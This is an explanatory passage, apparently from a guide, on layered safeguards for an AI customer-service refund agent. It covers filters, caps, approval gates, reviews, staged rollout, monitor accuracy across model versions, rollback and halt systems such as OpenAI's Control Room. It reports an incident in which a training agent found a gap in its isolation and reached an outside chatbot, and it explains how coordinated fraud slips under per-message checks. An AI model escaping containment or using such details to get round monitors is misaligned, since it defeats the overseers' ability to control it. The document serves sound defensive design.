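A customer complains that a $400 coffee machine arrived three days late. The shop pays $20 for late delivery, but the agent mistakenly treats the parcel as missing and proposes a full refund. The content filter passes the message because it is only a polite complaint, and the refund fits within the hourly cap. The approval gate holds the refund because it exceeds $100. An employee sees that someone signed for the parcel, refuses the $400 and approves $20.

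If employees catch 90% of such errors, the average overpayment falls from $380 to $38. A similar mistake with a $90 machine would go through, costing the shop $70. Reviewing all 228 smaller refunds each day would cost $456 in employees' time, at $2 per refund. If 1% of them contained a $70 mistake, even a perfect reviewer would save only about $160, so the shop is better off checking a sample afterwards.

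Starting at 2 p.m., two of the 40 fraudulent accounts report every hour that their $60 headphones never arrived. Each message looks ordinary, each amount is below $100, and the extra $120 an hour fits under the cap. By midnight the agent has paid 20 claims, or $1,200. The review then finds that all 20 accounts use the same two delivery addresses, and it holds further refunds to those addresses. An employee who sees the whole group can refuse the remaining 20 claims, which would have cost another $1,200.

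If the fraudsters sent all 40 claims in one hour, the cap would take effect first. With $300 already paid to other customers, the agent could pay 11 of the claims before the rest needed approval.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), discussing barriers against accidents at particle accelerators, points out that response time is a separate property from reliability and independence. The midnight review is accurate but slow. If it ran every hour, it would find the group after six claims, limiting the loss to $360. The shop could also wait a day before paying refunds to new accounts, so that no money leaves before the review, but honest new customers would have to wait too.

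The review should hold refunds rather than reject them, because five students in one residence may all have lost parcels from the same van. If the filter and the cap each delay 0.5% of honest requests, the gate delays 5% and the review delays 1%, then together they delay about 17 customers a day. At the $4 per delay used earlier, that costs $68 a day, so the controls have to prevent more than $68 in daily losses to be worth running.

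### Introducing a control and keeping it accurate

An operator can first run a new filter silently, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate in such a trial on live traffic. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent trial of a program that checks a live agent system for fabricated content. On its first run, the checker wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as fabricated text. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before the false alarm could recur daily, and the checker raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

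Those 26 days without an alarm are only limited evidence that the checker rarely raises false ones. A checker that raised a false alarm on one day in nine would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 26 days. A period without alarms also can't show that the checker catches real fabrications. The evidence for that came from six prepared cases, all of which it caught.

The next step is to let the control act on a small share of traffic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends doing this after offline tests and a silent trial. It recommends full release only after the operator has tested monitoring and rollback to the old version. Unlike a silent trial, a partial release shows how people respond to being blocked.

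The right share of traffic to test depends on the volume. At 5% of traffic, the shop would test its filter on 12 requests a day and see a false alarm about once every 17 days. At the same share, an operator with 10 million exchanges a day would test half a million. OpenAI tries different settings for its own coding agents with different teams or user groups, then uses logs of blocks and prompts to find what to adjust.

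*SECUREVENT* (2026), a design for security monitoring, recommends matching the response to the level of confidence in the alarm. A weak signal only creates an alert, a medium one might require the user to log in again, and a strong one slows or isolates the traffic.

After release, the operator has to sample what the control let through. If the shop checks 300 of the roughly 6,840 small refunds its agent pays in a month and finds three mistakes, the estimate for the month is 68 mistakes, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 200. Sampling works poorly for organised fraud, because the sample would contain fewer than two of the 40 false claims on average, and each would look ordinary by itself.

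Replacing the model that runs a control can change the control's behaviour even if its instructions stay the same. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked four of 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but wrongly blocked 76. Some of the difference came from how the test presented the actions, since Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly blocked only six in an earlier run. Operators therefore need to repeat their tests with the exact prompts and model they use.

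An operator may not know that the model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but an older version completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record of each call, so operators should log that field and check it.

New attacks also make filters less accurate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) suggests comparing the filter with a second model that the attacker hasn't targeted, and investigating when the two disagree more than usual. This check would miss an attack that fools both models. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), retraining raised a classifier's catch rate by 6.3 percentage points but also increased wrongful blocks.

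OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI added new tests and a monitor that follows whole sessions, then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. The company then restored limited access. Recreating past failures shows whether the safeguards work on those failures, but finding new ones still requires further use or fresh attacks.

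### Stopping the system

Suppose an update causes the shop's agent to pay some refunds twice. The shop can disable the refund tool and leave the agent answering questions. If the agent might reach the payment service another way, the shop should also revoke the agent's payment key. The agent needs its own key for this, because revoking a key shared with the website would stop the website's payments too.

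The shop can also restore the version from before the update. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes such a rollback in July 2025, after a faulty code change disrupted the model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT search for about 35. A rollback doesn't recover money already paid, and it can remove a recent security fix along with the fault.

The broadest measure is to halt all output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's models from training to public release. It says OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35-second limit applies to the company's own training and internal research systems, not to ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI can take public services offline by separate means.

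OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the halt. When a monitor or a person halts a job, Control Room marks it as stopped. The job needs permission for each request for model output, so its next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions. The halt works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models also stop. This is safer, but a fault there can interrupt all the research that relies on it.

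The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent still ran for two and a half hours. An agent paying out $1,000 an hour would pay out about $10 in 35 seconds but $2,500 in two and a half hours. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a research job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

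Cutting off a model also doesn't stop ordinary programs it has already started. If the shop's agent had launched a script to pay a list of refunds, the script could keep running without the model. The shop would also have to revoke the payment key, then use the log to find the payments it needs to recover.
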